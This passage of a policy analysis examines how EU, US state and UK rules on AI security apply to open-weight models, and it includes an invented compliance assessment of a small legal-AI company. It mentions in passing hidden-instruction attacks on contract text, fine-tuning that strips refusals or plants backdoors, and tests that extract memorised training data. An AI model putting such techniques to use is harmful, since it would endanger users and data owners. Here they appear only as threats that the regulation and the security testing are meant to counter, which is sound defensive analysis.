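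Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and fuller information within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the duty covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies.

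The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broad enough to cover the hidden-text flaw in the legal model. If the seller of the contract-checking program had reliable evidence that fraudsters were using white text to hide clauses from its customers, it would have to send the warning within a day, even if the flaw had no CVE number.

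Stewards might not have to report yet. Article 14, which took effect in September, applies directly to manufacturers and to stewards only through Article 24. If Article 24 takes effect with the main part of the Act in December 2027, stewards' reporting duties start then. A publisher that learns of an attack before that date can still report it voluntarily.

### Are weights software?

All of this assumes that a model is software, which the Act defines as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". The European Commission says that code can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which a computer must first compile or interpret. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads and uses in calculations, so they are neither kind of code. On a strict reading, a file containing only weights isn't software, and selling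 it wouldn't make anyone a manufacturer.

BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* uses a broader definition of software: any code that lets someone give orders to a computer. Even this definition doesn't clearly cover weights. It would cover the instructions in a pickle file but probably not the numbers in a safetensors file. A publisher could then avoid the Act by choosing safetensors, the safer format. That would reward a good decision, but it would also free the publisher from duties unrelated to file format, such as handling reports of flaws.

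Whether weights are in scope matters less for complete systems such as the contract-checking program, which is software that includes the weights. Slides by Garberding (2026) describe AI systems as products with digital elements, and Article 12 of the Act supports this view because it coordinates the Act with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Most model releases also include code, such as scripts for running the model, and that code can be in scope even if the weights aren't.

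If weights count as software, their source code could be the training code and data, because the developer used these to produce the weights, as a programmer uses source code to produce a program. A release of weights alone would then not be open-source software, even under the MIT licence.

The other view is that a model's source code is its weights. The European Commission reasons that users need source code because they can't practically modify software without it. People can modify a model without its training data, as the many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face show. This argument is persuasive for ordinary adaptation but weaker for security, because somebody who wants to find and remove poisoned documents needs the training data.

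The Act treats supply in a business context as commercial even when it is free, and its lenient rule for software that earns no money applies only to free and open-source software. If weights are software but a weights-only release doesn't qualify as open source, a company that gives its model away could have all the duties of a manufacturer. A licence that forbids commercial use would have the same effect, because it doesn't grant all the rights required for open-source software.

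The Commission's draft doesn't mention weights in its definition of code. According to Orrick, the Commission has indicated that future guidance may address how the Act fits with the AI Act. In the meantime, a company that publishes a model should at least meet the duties of a steward. Those duties require little beyond the vulnerability policy and incident plan that the UK Code already asks for, and they would be useful even if the Act did not apply.

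### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act regulates models directly, so it doesn't matter under the Act whether weights are code. A *provider* is a developer that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*.

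Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory. The exemption expressly covers publication of weights, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not mention, but it doesn't require providers to publish the training data.

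A provider loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this includes licensing the model free to some users but charging for commercial use. It also includes collecting personal data in return for access, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially.

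The exemption sensibly lets the provider publish information instead of delivering it to each customer, but the provider can publish less than it would otherwise have to deliver. The waived documentation would have described where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it. An open provider only has to publish a summary of the main sources, which is much less detailed than the log that provision 8.2.1 of the UK Code recommends. The law firm could therefore receive a model that qualifies for the exemption and still lack information it needs for a security assessment.

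Other rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An organisation that builds one on an open model is the system's provider and must meet the rules itself. According to the Open Source Initiative, the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for some of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that meets that Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems if its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection.

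### Systemic risk and the security commitment

The exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which are broadly the most capable ones. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk have all four duties from Article 53. Under Article 55, they must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

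The last duty has no exception for published weights, so read literally, it would require a provider to protect a model that anyone can download. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, solves this in Commitment 6 of its safety and security chapter. Signatories commit to protecting a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until they make its parameters publicly available for download or securely delete them.

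This wording has the advantage of setting a definite end date while leaving the duty in full force until then, when a theft could still pre-empt the decision on whether to publish. It also applies to each model separately, so a company that publishes one model still has to protect a larger one that it keeps private. Offering a model through an API doesn't end the duty, because customers can't download the parameters.

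The commitment mainly protects secrets, so it makes sense for it to end altogether when the weights are published. But that end date is too broad for a general security code, because the official file still needs protection against tampering after publication. If a security standard copied the wording for all protection of weights, it would also end the duties to protect the upload account, the signing key and the published hashes.

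The commitment's second exception covers models that are less capable than at least one model anyone can download, even if the provider never publishes its own model. A thief who only wants to use a model would gain little from stealing one that is worse than a free one.

It is harder to say when one model is inferior to another. A closed model may be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, and a thief might want it for that ability. A provider should therefore compare dangerous abilities one by one instead of relying on an average score. The exception matters more as open models improve. If they trail the best closed models by a year or less, a closed model could lose the commitment's protection within about a year of its release. Theft could still harm the company and expose private training data. Those are good reasons to protect the model, but they are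 not the risks this commitment addresses.

The Code of Practice binds only those who sign it. Meta, one of the best-known publishers of open weights at the time, refused to sign. A provider that doesn't sign still has the duty in Article 55 and must show in another way that its protection is adequate.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

In the UK Code, anyone who adapts a model is a Developer. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a general-purpose model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

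Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a modifier should become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Many modifiers don't know how much the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its modification.

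The threshold exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. The legal model's publisher almost certainly has no provider duties if it adapted a popular open model using contracts and court decisions. The AI Act therefore avoids the UK Code's problem with private users who fine-tune a model for themselves.

But computing power is a poor measure of security risk, because someone could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the threshold. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training, and training that removes a model's refusals or plants a backdoor can take equally little compute.

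The Cyber Resilience Act instead uses a test of *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if it affects whether a product meets the essential security requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the test depends on risk rather than the size of the change. Anyone who makes a substantial change and supplies the result commercially becomes a manufacturer. Orrick adds that their duties cover only the modified parts if the change doesn't affect the security of the product as a whole.

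Suppose a company sells a program containing a language model, and a reseller gives the model a few hours of extra training that weakens its resistance to hidden instructions. This would probably be a substantial modification under the risk-based test, although it would use far less computing power than the AI Act's threshold. The risk-based test suits a security code better, but it is harder to apply. A modifier can look up or estimate how much computing power it used, but has to test the model to see whether the risk has changed. Further training affects all the weights, so it may also be impossible to say which part of the model is "modified".

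### California's duty for unreleased weights

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

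The security duty therefore covers only unreleased weights. The legislature tied it to the weights rather than to the model's launch, which matters for hosted services. Under SB 53, a company *deploys* a model when it makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, so both an API and a public download count. The duty continues after an API launch because the weights are still unreleased, and it ends for any weights the company releases for public download. As in the EU's Code of Practice, the duty then no longer protects the official file against tampering.

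The rest of SB 53 has no exemption for open releases. A frontier developer must publish a report on a model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its framework must cover how it reviews these assessments when deciding whether to deploy. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation isn't deployment, so a developer can let selected testers examine the weights before it has to publish anything.

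SB 53 handles comparisons with existing models differently from the Code of Practice. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is already public only if a similar version is available from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore cannot disregard a risk just because another open model gives the same dangerous answers. This helps prevent the gradual increase in risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

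Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The legislature did not add the word "unreleased" here. Downloading public weights isn't unauthorised, but modifying them in breach of the licence may be. If such a modification leads to someone being hurt, the developer arguably has to report it once it finds out. It doesn't have to search for such cases, because the deadline starts with discovery.

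A large developer should be careful about what it promises in its framework, because SB 53 requires it to comply with the framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the developer promises to log all use of a model and then publishes the weights, it can't keep that promise.

Fine-tuning an open frontier model doesn't normally make someone a frontier developer. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training when it classifies the model, but a person becomes a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or plan to use, enough to pass the threshold. The small organisations discussed so far are well below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider the open-source community's views.

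### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, describes a version that required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

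A limit on releasing dangerous models would affect open developers more than others, because they can't withdraw a model if they misjudge the risk. A short reporting deadline affects open developers less, because it helps most when the developer can see an incident as it happens.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. For an open release, auditors can check how the developer protected the weights before publication, what it tested and why it decided to publish. They can't audit the copies that other people run, so the audit will be most useful before the release.

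### The shutdown duty California rejected

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt directly with the problem of switching off a published model. It would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". If read without any limit, this requirement would have made open releases impossible.

The bill's final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and the operation of any copies or derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that published its model's weights would have needed a way to shut down the model on its own servers but not on the law firm's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court has tested the definition.

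The definition, which doesn't mention open source, is still a good example of how to limit a duty without exempting a whole class of developers. A company that hosts an open model must be able to stop that copy, because it controls it. It would have no such duty for a copy of a closed model it had sold to a customer to run on the customer's own machines. The same phrase would suit the UK Code's provisions on monitoring (12.3 and 12.4), where the difficulty is also control.

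The bill limited the shutdown duty but would still have given developers some responsibility for published copies. It would have forbidden them to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would thus have had to consider the risks from copies they couldn't control when deciding whether to release the model, while they could still act. Opponents argued that developers couldn't predict what others would do with their models. The worst-case tests that OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss suggest that a wealthy developer can investigate some of what others might do, but can't rule out every dangerous modification.

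### Duties waived and kept

| Law and situation | What triggers the duty | What is waived or ends | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: steward | An organisation gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use | Conformity assessment, CE marking, support period and fines | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, and reporting that depends on the steward's role |
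| Cyber Resilience Act: seller | A company commercially supplies a product containing an open model | Nothing | All manufacturer duties, including checks on free components |
| AI Act: open-source general-purpose model | A provider puts the model on the EU market | Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model | Copyright policy and summary of training content |
| AI Act and Code of Practice: systemic risk | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | For signatories, protection of the weights once anyone can download them | Documentation, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports |
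| AI Act: modified model | The modifier uses more than a third of the original computing power | All provider duties below the threshold | Duties for the modification above it |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; for a safety framework, also revenue above $500 million | Security of the weights after their release | Transparency report and incident reports; for large developers, also risk assessments |
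| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Development of a very large model | Shutdown of copies that the developer doesn't control | Shutdown of its own copies and the ban on unreasonably risky releases |

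## What does a completed assessment look like for a real release?

In this invented case, a company with ten staff downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 200 million tokens of contracts. It plans to publish the new weights and sell access to the fine-tuned model through its own API. Most of the contracts come from public company filings, but 30 million tokens come from about 6,000 confidential contracts that clients sent in for review.

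Before the release, the company asks an assessor to check it against the UK Code. The assessment is based on a statement of applicability, which lists every provision and records whether it applies, why, and what the company has done about it. Companies certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, already write one for that standard. The Code doesn't require one, but the format suits this release because the company can answer separately for the download and the API. ETSI counts 72 provisions, so the company gives 144 answers, though many are the same for both. For example, one vulnerability disclosure policy can cover the whole company.

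### The company's roles

Under DSIT's definitions, the company is a Developer for both the download and the API because it adapted the model. It is a System Operator only for the API, where it runs the model for customers under contract.

The company is also a Data Custodian, because it controls who may use the clients' contracts. A small company can easily overlook this role, but provision 2.5 requires Data Custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Under provision 2.1.1, the company must also include whoever fills this role in its discussions about what data the system needs. The assessor should ask who that was and what they decided about the clients' contracts.

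### The modifier threshold

The company also wants to know whether fine-tuning makes it a provider under the EU's AI Act. The one-third rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments to the Act, still treats the guidelines as current and mentions no change for modifiers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes Commission answers that say duties may also depend on who has operational control of the modified system. The Commission has said its approach may change, so the company should record the date it checked the rule.

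Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
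| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (200 × 10<sup>6</sup>) | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The fine-tuning used about 0.001% as much compute as the original training. Both calculations use the same parameter count, so the company could have compared only the token counts. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 25,000 times as many as it used.

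The fine-tuning also used about 3,500 times less compute than the Commission's fallback threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the result would be the same if the company couldn't estimate the compute used to train the original model. The company is therefore not a provider of the model under the AI Act, but it is still a Developer under the UK Code, which has no such threshold. The assessor can check the calculation against the training log, which should show how many tokens the company used and how many times it went through them.

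### The statement of applicability

The table covers twelve provisions that need different answers for the download and the API. According to Wired-Gov, ETSI was still developing its specification for assessors in January 2026, so the evidence in the last column is suggested, not official.

| Provision | Download | API | Reason for the difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Match use to the sensitivity of the data (shall) | Applies; not met | Applies; met if clients agreed to this use | Anyone can obtain the weights, but only customers can use the API | Clients' permissions and a written decision by the person responsible for their data |
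| 5.4.2 Protect confidential data and weights (shall) | Applies to client contracts; not met | Applies to client contracts; partly met | The weights may contain client text, which the API can filter | List of people with access to the contracts; record of the data used for each version |
| 6.2 Protect the API (shall) | Does not apply | Applies | The provision covers only developers that offer an API | Rate-limit settings and a test in which the assessor exceeds the limit |
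| 7.3 Re-run evaluations (shall) | Applies to the original model | Applies to the original model and each version the company hosts | Downloaders evaluate the versions they use | The company's scores beside the published ones |
| 8.1.2 Release hashes (shall) | Applies | Does not apply unless another company hosts the model | API customers don't receive the files | A hash the assessor computes from a fresh download |
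| 9.1 Test before release (shall) | Test the file and likely modified copies | Test the model together with its filters | Downloaders can change the model and omit the filters | Reports dated before the release that give the hash of the tested file |
| 9.4 Check outputs for private information (should) | Applies before release; not met | Applies; partly met | The company can't filter the outputs of downloaded copies | Extraction tests on contracts used in training and similar ones held back |
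| 10.3 Support people during incidents (should) | Publish an incident page | Agree on a process in customer contracts | Downloaders have no contract with the company | The page, the contract clause and notes from a rehearsal |
| 11.1 Provide updates and notify operators (shall) | Post the new version and write to a mailing list | Replace the hosted model and email every customer | The company doesn't know all downloaders | A test notice sent by each route |
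| 12.1 Log system and user actions (shall) | Does not apply to the company | Applies | This is a System Operator's duty | One day's logs and the settings for deleting them |
| 12.4 Monitor performance (should) | No copy for the company to monitor | Applies | The company sees only the copy it runs | Monthly results from a fixed set of tests |
| 13.2 Delete data on retirement (shall) | Delete private data and unreleased versions | Also delete customers' uploads and server settings | Other people keep their downloaded copies | Deletion record approved by the person responsible for client data |

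Evidence for one provision can reveal a failure under another. Customers will send confidential contracts to the API, so logging every request in full would create a second store of confidential text. For 12.1, Sotiropoulos advises the chatbot's builder to record details such as times and session numbers, but not full prompts unless they are anonymised or needed to investigate a fault. The assessor should search the sample logs for contract text.

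The company also can't copy the guide's open-access answer to 12.4 into the API column. That entry reads "No action taken" because the model is new and does not learn from its users. The model won't stay new, and the second reason is incomplete because customers may send new kinds of contract even if the weights never change. For 13.2, Sotiropoulos tells the API company to warn customers before it closes the service and to delete their uploads once the notice period ends. The assessor can look for that period in the customer contract.

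### Client contracts in the weights

All three "not met" answers for the download have the same cause. To check whether the model has memorised client text, the company selects 500 client contracts used for training and 500 similar ones it held back. It then takes a distinctive clause from each contract and runs the extraction test that Cooper and colleagues used on books.

In this invented case, 14 clauses from the training contracts reach the study's 0.1% threshold and none from the other contracts do, so the model probably isn't just good at predicting standard legal wording.

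For the API, the company adds a filter that compares each answer with the client contracts and blocks long matches. The filter would catch these 14 clauses if the model repeated them word for word, but a customer might still obtain a paraphrase or a translation. Rate limits add little protection, because a customer making ten requests a minute could make 1,000 attempts in under two hours, which is about how many it takes to see a clause with a probability of 0.1%. The API also shouldn't reveal the probability of each token, because a customer could use those figures to confirm a suspected clause without waiting for it to appear.

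The download would have no such filter. Provision 5.4.2 normally stops covering weights when the developer publishes them, but the clients' contracts are still confidential, so the company can't treat these weights as public just because it has decided to release them.

The company can solve the problem by training a separate version for publication on the 170 million tokens from public filings. It has to start again from the original model, because further training on public contracts might not remove what the current version has memorised. The new training needs about 8.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which would take about 45 minutes on a rented server with eight processors, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The cost therefore does not justify publishing the first version. The company then repeats the extraction test. If the new version still does better on the 500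 contracts from the training set, some client text has probably remained in the data, for example because a client's contract also appeared in a public filing.

The company can keep the first version on the API if the clients agree. It would then have two models, and some answers in the statement would change. Under 5.4.2, it would have to protect the hosted weights, because it has not published them. Rate limits would again help stop customers from using the API to train a copy. The company would also have to test the two models separately under 9.1.

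### A whole principle marked "not applicable"

In its first draft, the company marks all of Principle 6, on infrastructure, "not applicable" to the download because it runs no servers for downloaders. It may have taken this from the guide, which gives two of the three controls under 6.2 that label in the open-access scenario.

Principle 6 has six provisions, and only 6.2 depends on offering an API. The company still has to control access to its models and data (6.1), separate its development environment (6.3), publish a disclosure policy (6.4) and prepare for incidents (6.5). If it rents its training servers, it should also check that the contract supports these duties (6.6).

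The assessor can spot this mistake by counting the rows, because a statement with fewer than 72 has omitted or merged provisions. If the company gives the six provisions separate rows but the same reason, the assessor should compare that reason with the wording of each provision. The assessor can also ask who is able to replace the file on the download page. If anyone in the office can, the company has infrastructure to protect.

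### A licence clause counted as a technical control

For 9.4, the company first offers a licence term that forbids users to extract training data. The term doesn't remove client text from the weights. The assessor would notice that the company has supplied a legal document where a test result is needed, and could then prompt the model with the opening of one of the 14 memorised clauses, which will produce the same output with or without the licence term.

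The same mistake can occur under 6.2 if the company points to terms of use that forbid excessive requests but hasn't set a rate limit. The assessor can check this by sending too many requests and seeing whether the server refuses them.

Licence terms are useful evidence for 4.5, which recommends making End-users aware of prohibited uses. Sotiropoulos lists telling users about these uses and monitoring for them as separate controls, and mentions the licence only under the first. A model whose licence bans certain uses can still count as open source under the AI Act, because the European Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on phishing would probably qualify, but a ban on all commercial use would not.

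### An open-source exemption claimed for the paid API

The company's draft also marks 12.1 "less applicable" to the API because the model is open-source, borrowing DSIT's phrase about open models. But the company runs this copy itself and receives every request. The assessor can ask whether the company could keep logs if it had never published the weights. It could, and publishing them hasn't changed that, so openness isn't a valid reason for marking 12.1 "less applicable".

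The company might make a similar claim under the AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. It doesn't need the exemption, because its fine-tuning is far below the threshold for becoming a provider. If it were a provider, the version trained only on public filings could qualify even though the company sells another version, because the European Commission allows providers to sell optional services, including premium versions, alongside a free model without losing the exemption for the free one. The version trained on client contracts could not qualify, because its weights aren't public and customers have to pay to use it.

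The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, but this wouldn't help either, because the company has ten staff and the EU's definition of a microenterprise requires fewer than ten.

To find out which version the API uses, the assessor can compute the hash of the file on the company's server and compare it with the published hash. If the two differ, the company has to explain why. It may have compressed the published model to save memory. If so, it should be able to produce the same file by repeating the compression. If it can't, the assessor should ask for the training record of the hosted version and check whether it includes the clients' contracts.

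## How could a standard be written for developers who do not control deployment?

In the invented case, the company could claim an exemption for its paid API because DSIT's sentence about open-source models doesn't specify which duties it affects or why. Drafters have at least five alternatives to such a general caveat. They can attach a condition to each duty, name a substitute for duties a developer can't perform, or create a lighter role for some publishers. They can also increase duties with a model's capability, or apply most of them when the developer is deciding whether to release it.

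### What respondents said about open source

The caveat dates from the 2024 consultation, which drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) lists the themes respondents raised under each question. Open source is not among them and appears only in two of the government's replies, so probably few respondents mentioned it. The government didn't name the respondents, so readers can't tell which open-source bodies took part.

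In one of these replies, on the roles in the Code, the government extended the definition of Developer to anyone who adapts a model, "to reflect the open-source market", which gave duties to more people. It also accepted that some requirements for Developers "may not be applicable" to open-source models, but the Code, published the same day, uses the words "less applicable". An assessor can record that a duty doesn't apply but has no obvious way to record that it applies less.

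The other reply concerns provision 10.2.2, on what System Operators tell End-users. The draft covered a model's functionality, but respondents objected that this would be difficult to implement for open-source models, so the government limited the provision to security updates. This is the only provision the government says it changed because of open source. The change narrowed the duty for everyone, including operators of closed models, who may not have had this difficulty.

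The government could have put the details for open models in the Code itself, but it decided against adding sub-provisions because it didn't want the Code to be prescriptive. It also said that "a majority" of respondents supported the existing level of detail, but only 45% thought the draft was detailed enough, while 32% disagreed and the rest didn't know. Even among satisfied respondents who explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. The case for leaving open models to the guide was therefore weaker than the government suggested.

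### A different answer for ordinary software

In the Call for Views, the UK government expected organisations that follow the AI Code to follow its code for software too, because software is an integral part of AI systems. But the two codes treat open-source developers differently. The UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice*, published in 2025 and updated in January 2026, has 14 principles for companies that sell software to businesses. It does not consider open-source developers and maintainers its "primary audience", because they make no formal commitment to the people who use their software. End-users, and companies that build the software into their own products, have to manage any risks.

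One code therefore gives the publisher of the legal model dozens of duties as a Developer, while the software code is barely aimed at it. The software code's reasoning doesn't fit this publisher well, because the publisher has a formal commitment to the law firm that bought a support agreement. The reasoning also fits models less well than ordinary software, because users can look for faults in source code but can't read a file of weights in the same way.

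The software code has a table worth copying that assigns duties according to what an organisation does. Organisations that develop and sell software follow all four groups of principles. Resellers follow only the groups on maintenance and on communication with customers. Organisations that develop software without selling or distributing it follow the groups on secure design and on the build environment, and also the maintenance group where maintenance is their responsibility. A similar table for AI could separate publishing weights from running a model for others, and a company that does both would follow both rows.

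The government has also advised businesses on the risks they have to manage. Deloitte's *The proposed Code of Practice for software vendors* describes a separate government report on best practice for companies that use open-source software. A similar report on downloaded models would help AI operators, especially those that have no contact with the publisher.

### Six designs compared

| Design | How an assessor would check it | How a developer could abuse it |
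|---|---|---|
| General caveat plus guidance | Compare the developer's reasons with the examples in the guide | Call any inconvenient duty "less applicable" |
| Conditional duty | Find out whether the condition is true, for example whether an API exists | Have a partner company run the API |
| Named substitute | Inspect the substitute, such as a published security notice | Use the substitute even though the original duty is possible |
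| Lighter role | Examine the organisation's income, legal form and relationship to the model | Publish through a non-profit and earn the money through a related company |
| Duties that rise with capability | Review training records and test results | Train just below the threshold, or test the model badly |
| Duties at the decision to release | Read the dated tests and the decision, and match the hash of the tested file to the published one | Decide first and write the assessment afterwards |

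**A general caveat** is the easiest design to agree on because nobody has to settle the details. It helps developers whose releases the drafters did not foresee. ETSI can also revise a guide without the formal approval that a European Standard needs. However, small developers have to interpret the caveat without a lawyer, and assessors may reach different conclusions about identical releases.

Conditional wording helps developers of every size because they can usually check the condition themselves. ETSI's standard already uses it often. Under provision 10.1, for example, a Developer has to supply information about data use if it is "an external entity", and provision 5.4.1 makes each party's checks on data depend on its access to that data.

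Conditions need careful drafting, because a badly chosen one leaves a gap. Provision 6.2, for example, covers only a Developer that offers an API. Suppose a cloud company runs the legal model for customers without changing it. The company is a System Operator but not a Developer of the model, so 6.2 doesn't require it to protect the API. The publisher has no API, so 6.2 doesn't apply to it either. The condition correctly releases the publisher but doesn't transfer the duty to the cloud company, which could perform it.

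**Named substitutes** benefit operators most, because they replace each duty the developer can't perform with another protection, such as a public notice instead of an email. But they make the standard longer, and a substitute that names a particular technology can go out of date. A company that has its customers' email addresses shouldn't be able to meet 11.1 with a line in a changelog, so the substitute should be available only where the developer can't perform the original duty, and the developer should have to record why it can't.

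A lighter role, modelled on the EU's open-source software steward, would mainly help foundations and small teams by giving them a short list of duties instead of 72 provisions to work through. But operators would get less from the publisher and have to do more themselves.

This design would also make the steward's role depend partly on how an organisation earns money, whereas DSIT defines the existing roles by what an organisation does with a model. A large company that gives its weights away might qualify as a steward, although it could afford every test in Principle 9. A lighter role is easier to defend if it reduces formal processes and paperwork but keeps the duties that protect the published file, because a poisoned model is just as harmful to a hospital if volunteers made it.

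**Duties that rise with capability** spare the publishers of modest models from expensive tests and place the cost on companies that train the most capable ones. This approach suits misuse risks, since a more capable model can give an attacker more help, but it is much less suited to attacks on the model itself. A capability threshold would have exempted the flagged sentiment classifier, because the danger came from its file format, not its capabilities.

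Drafters could use the number of users as a second trigger for duties, but a publisher doesn't know that number before release. Drafters should therefore apply the duties on file safety, signing and provenance to every published model, and use capability only to decide how thoroughly a developer has to test for misuse.

Duties that apply at the release decision benefit everyone who later downloads the model, because the developer can still correct mistakes then. They take time and money, and a company may lose customers to a competitor that publishes sooner. A standard could limit the delay and expense by tying these duties to a staged release like Z.AI's, which a small team with a modest model could complete in a few weeks.

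Evidence for this design is easier to obtain than evidence for duties that continue after publication, because the developer holds all of it. The assessor can check whether the team set its criteria before it saw the results, and who had the authority to stop the release. But a thorough release decision doesn't help an operator who needs a fix two years later, so drafters would still need conditions and substitutes for the provisions on updates, monitoring and disposal.

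### Five provisions rewritten

The proposed texts below combine conditions with substitutes. They are illustrations, and neither DSIT nor ETSI has put them forward. The numbers in brackets are those of the European Standard, where any change would have to be made first. ETSI's drafting rules don't allow "must", so the texts use "shall".

| Provision | Existing duty, in short | Proposed text (illustration) |
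|---|---|---|
| 5.4.2 (5.2.1-4.2) | Developers shall protect training data and weights that could be confidential | Developers shall put proportionate protections in place for model weights until they publish them, and for training data and other model versions for as long as these remain unpublished. Developers shall protect the integrity of published files, including the accounts and keys that control them, for as long as they offer the files. |
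| 6.2 (5.2.2-2) | A Developer that offers an API shall mitigate attacks through it | A Developer or System Operator that runs an API or other interface for external users shall apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system through it. A Developer that supplies interface software for others to run shall switch on suitable controls by default. |
| 11.1 (5.4.1-1) | Developers shall provide security updates where possible and notify System Operators, who shall deliver them to End-users | Developers shall provide security updates and patches, where possible, and notify the System Operators they can contact. If others can obtain the model without giving contact details, the Developer shall also publish a signed notice that identifies the affected versions. System Operators shall check for such notices and deliver updates to End-users. |
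| 12.4 (5.4.2-4) | Developers and System Operators should monitor performance over time | Developers and System Operators should monitor the performance of the copies they run, to detect changes that could affect security. A Developer that publishes a model for others to run should supply tests that reveal such changes, and should review the reports it receives. |
| 13.2 (5.5.1-2) | On decommissioning, involve Data Custodians and securely delete applicable data and configuration details | A Developer or System Operator that decommissions a model or system shall involve Data Custodians and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details it holds. If others may still have copies, the Developer shall publish a notice and keep it available for at least five years, with the hashes of all released versions. |

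None of these texts mentions open source. The duties they set depend on who runs a copy of the model and who can obtain one, so a company that sells a closed model for customers to install on their own machines would have the same duties as the publisher of the legal model.

The government added 5.4.2 after the consultation to recognise that training data and weights might be confidential. The new text replaces "could be confidential" with an event whose date an assessor can establish. It would also clearly prevent the company in the invented case from publishing its first version, because the client contracts in that version's weights are still unpublished.

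The new 6.2 applies to a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. It also applies to a demonstration page on the publisher's website, which ETSI has so far mentioned only in a note in its guide.

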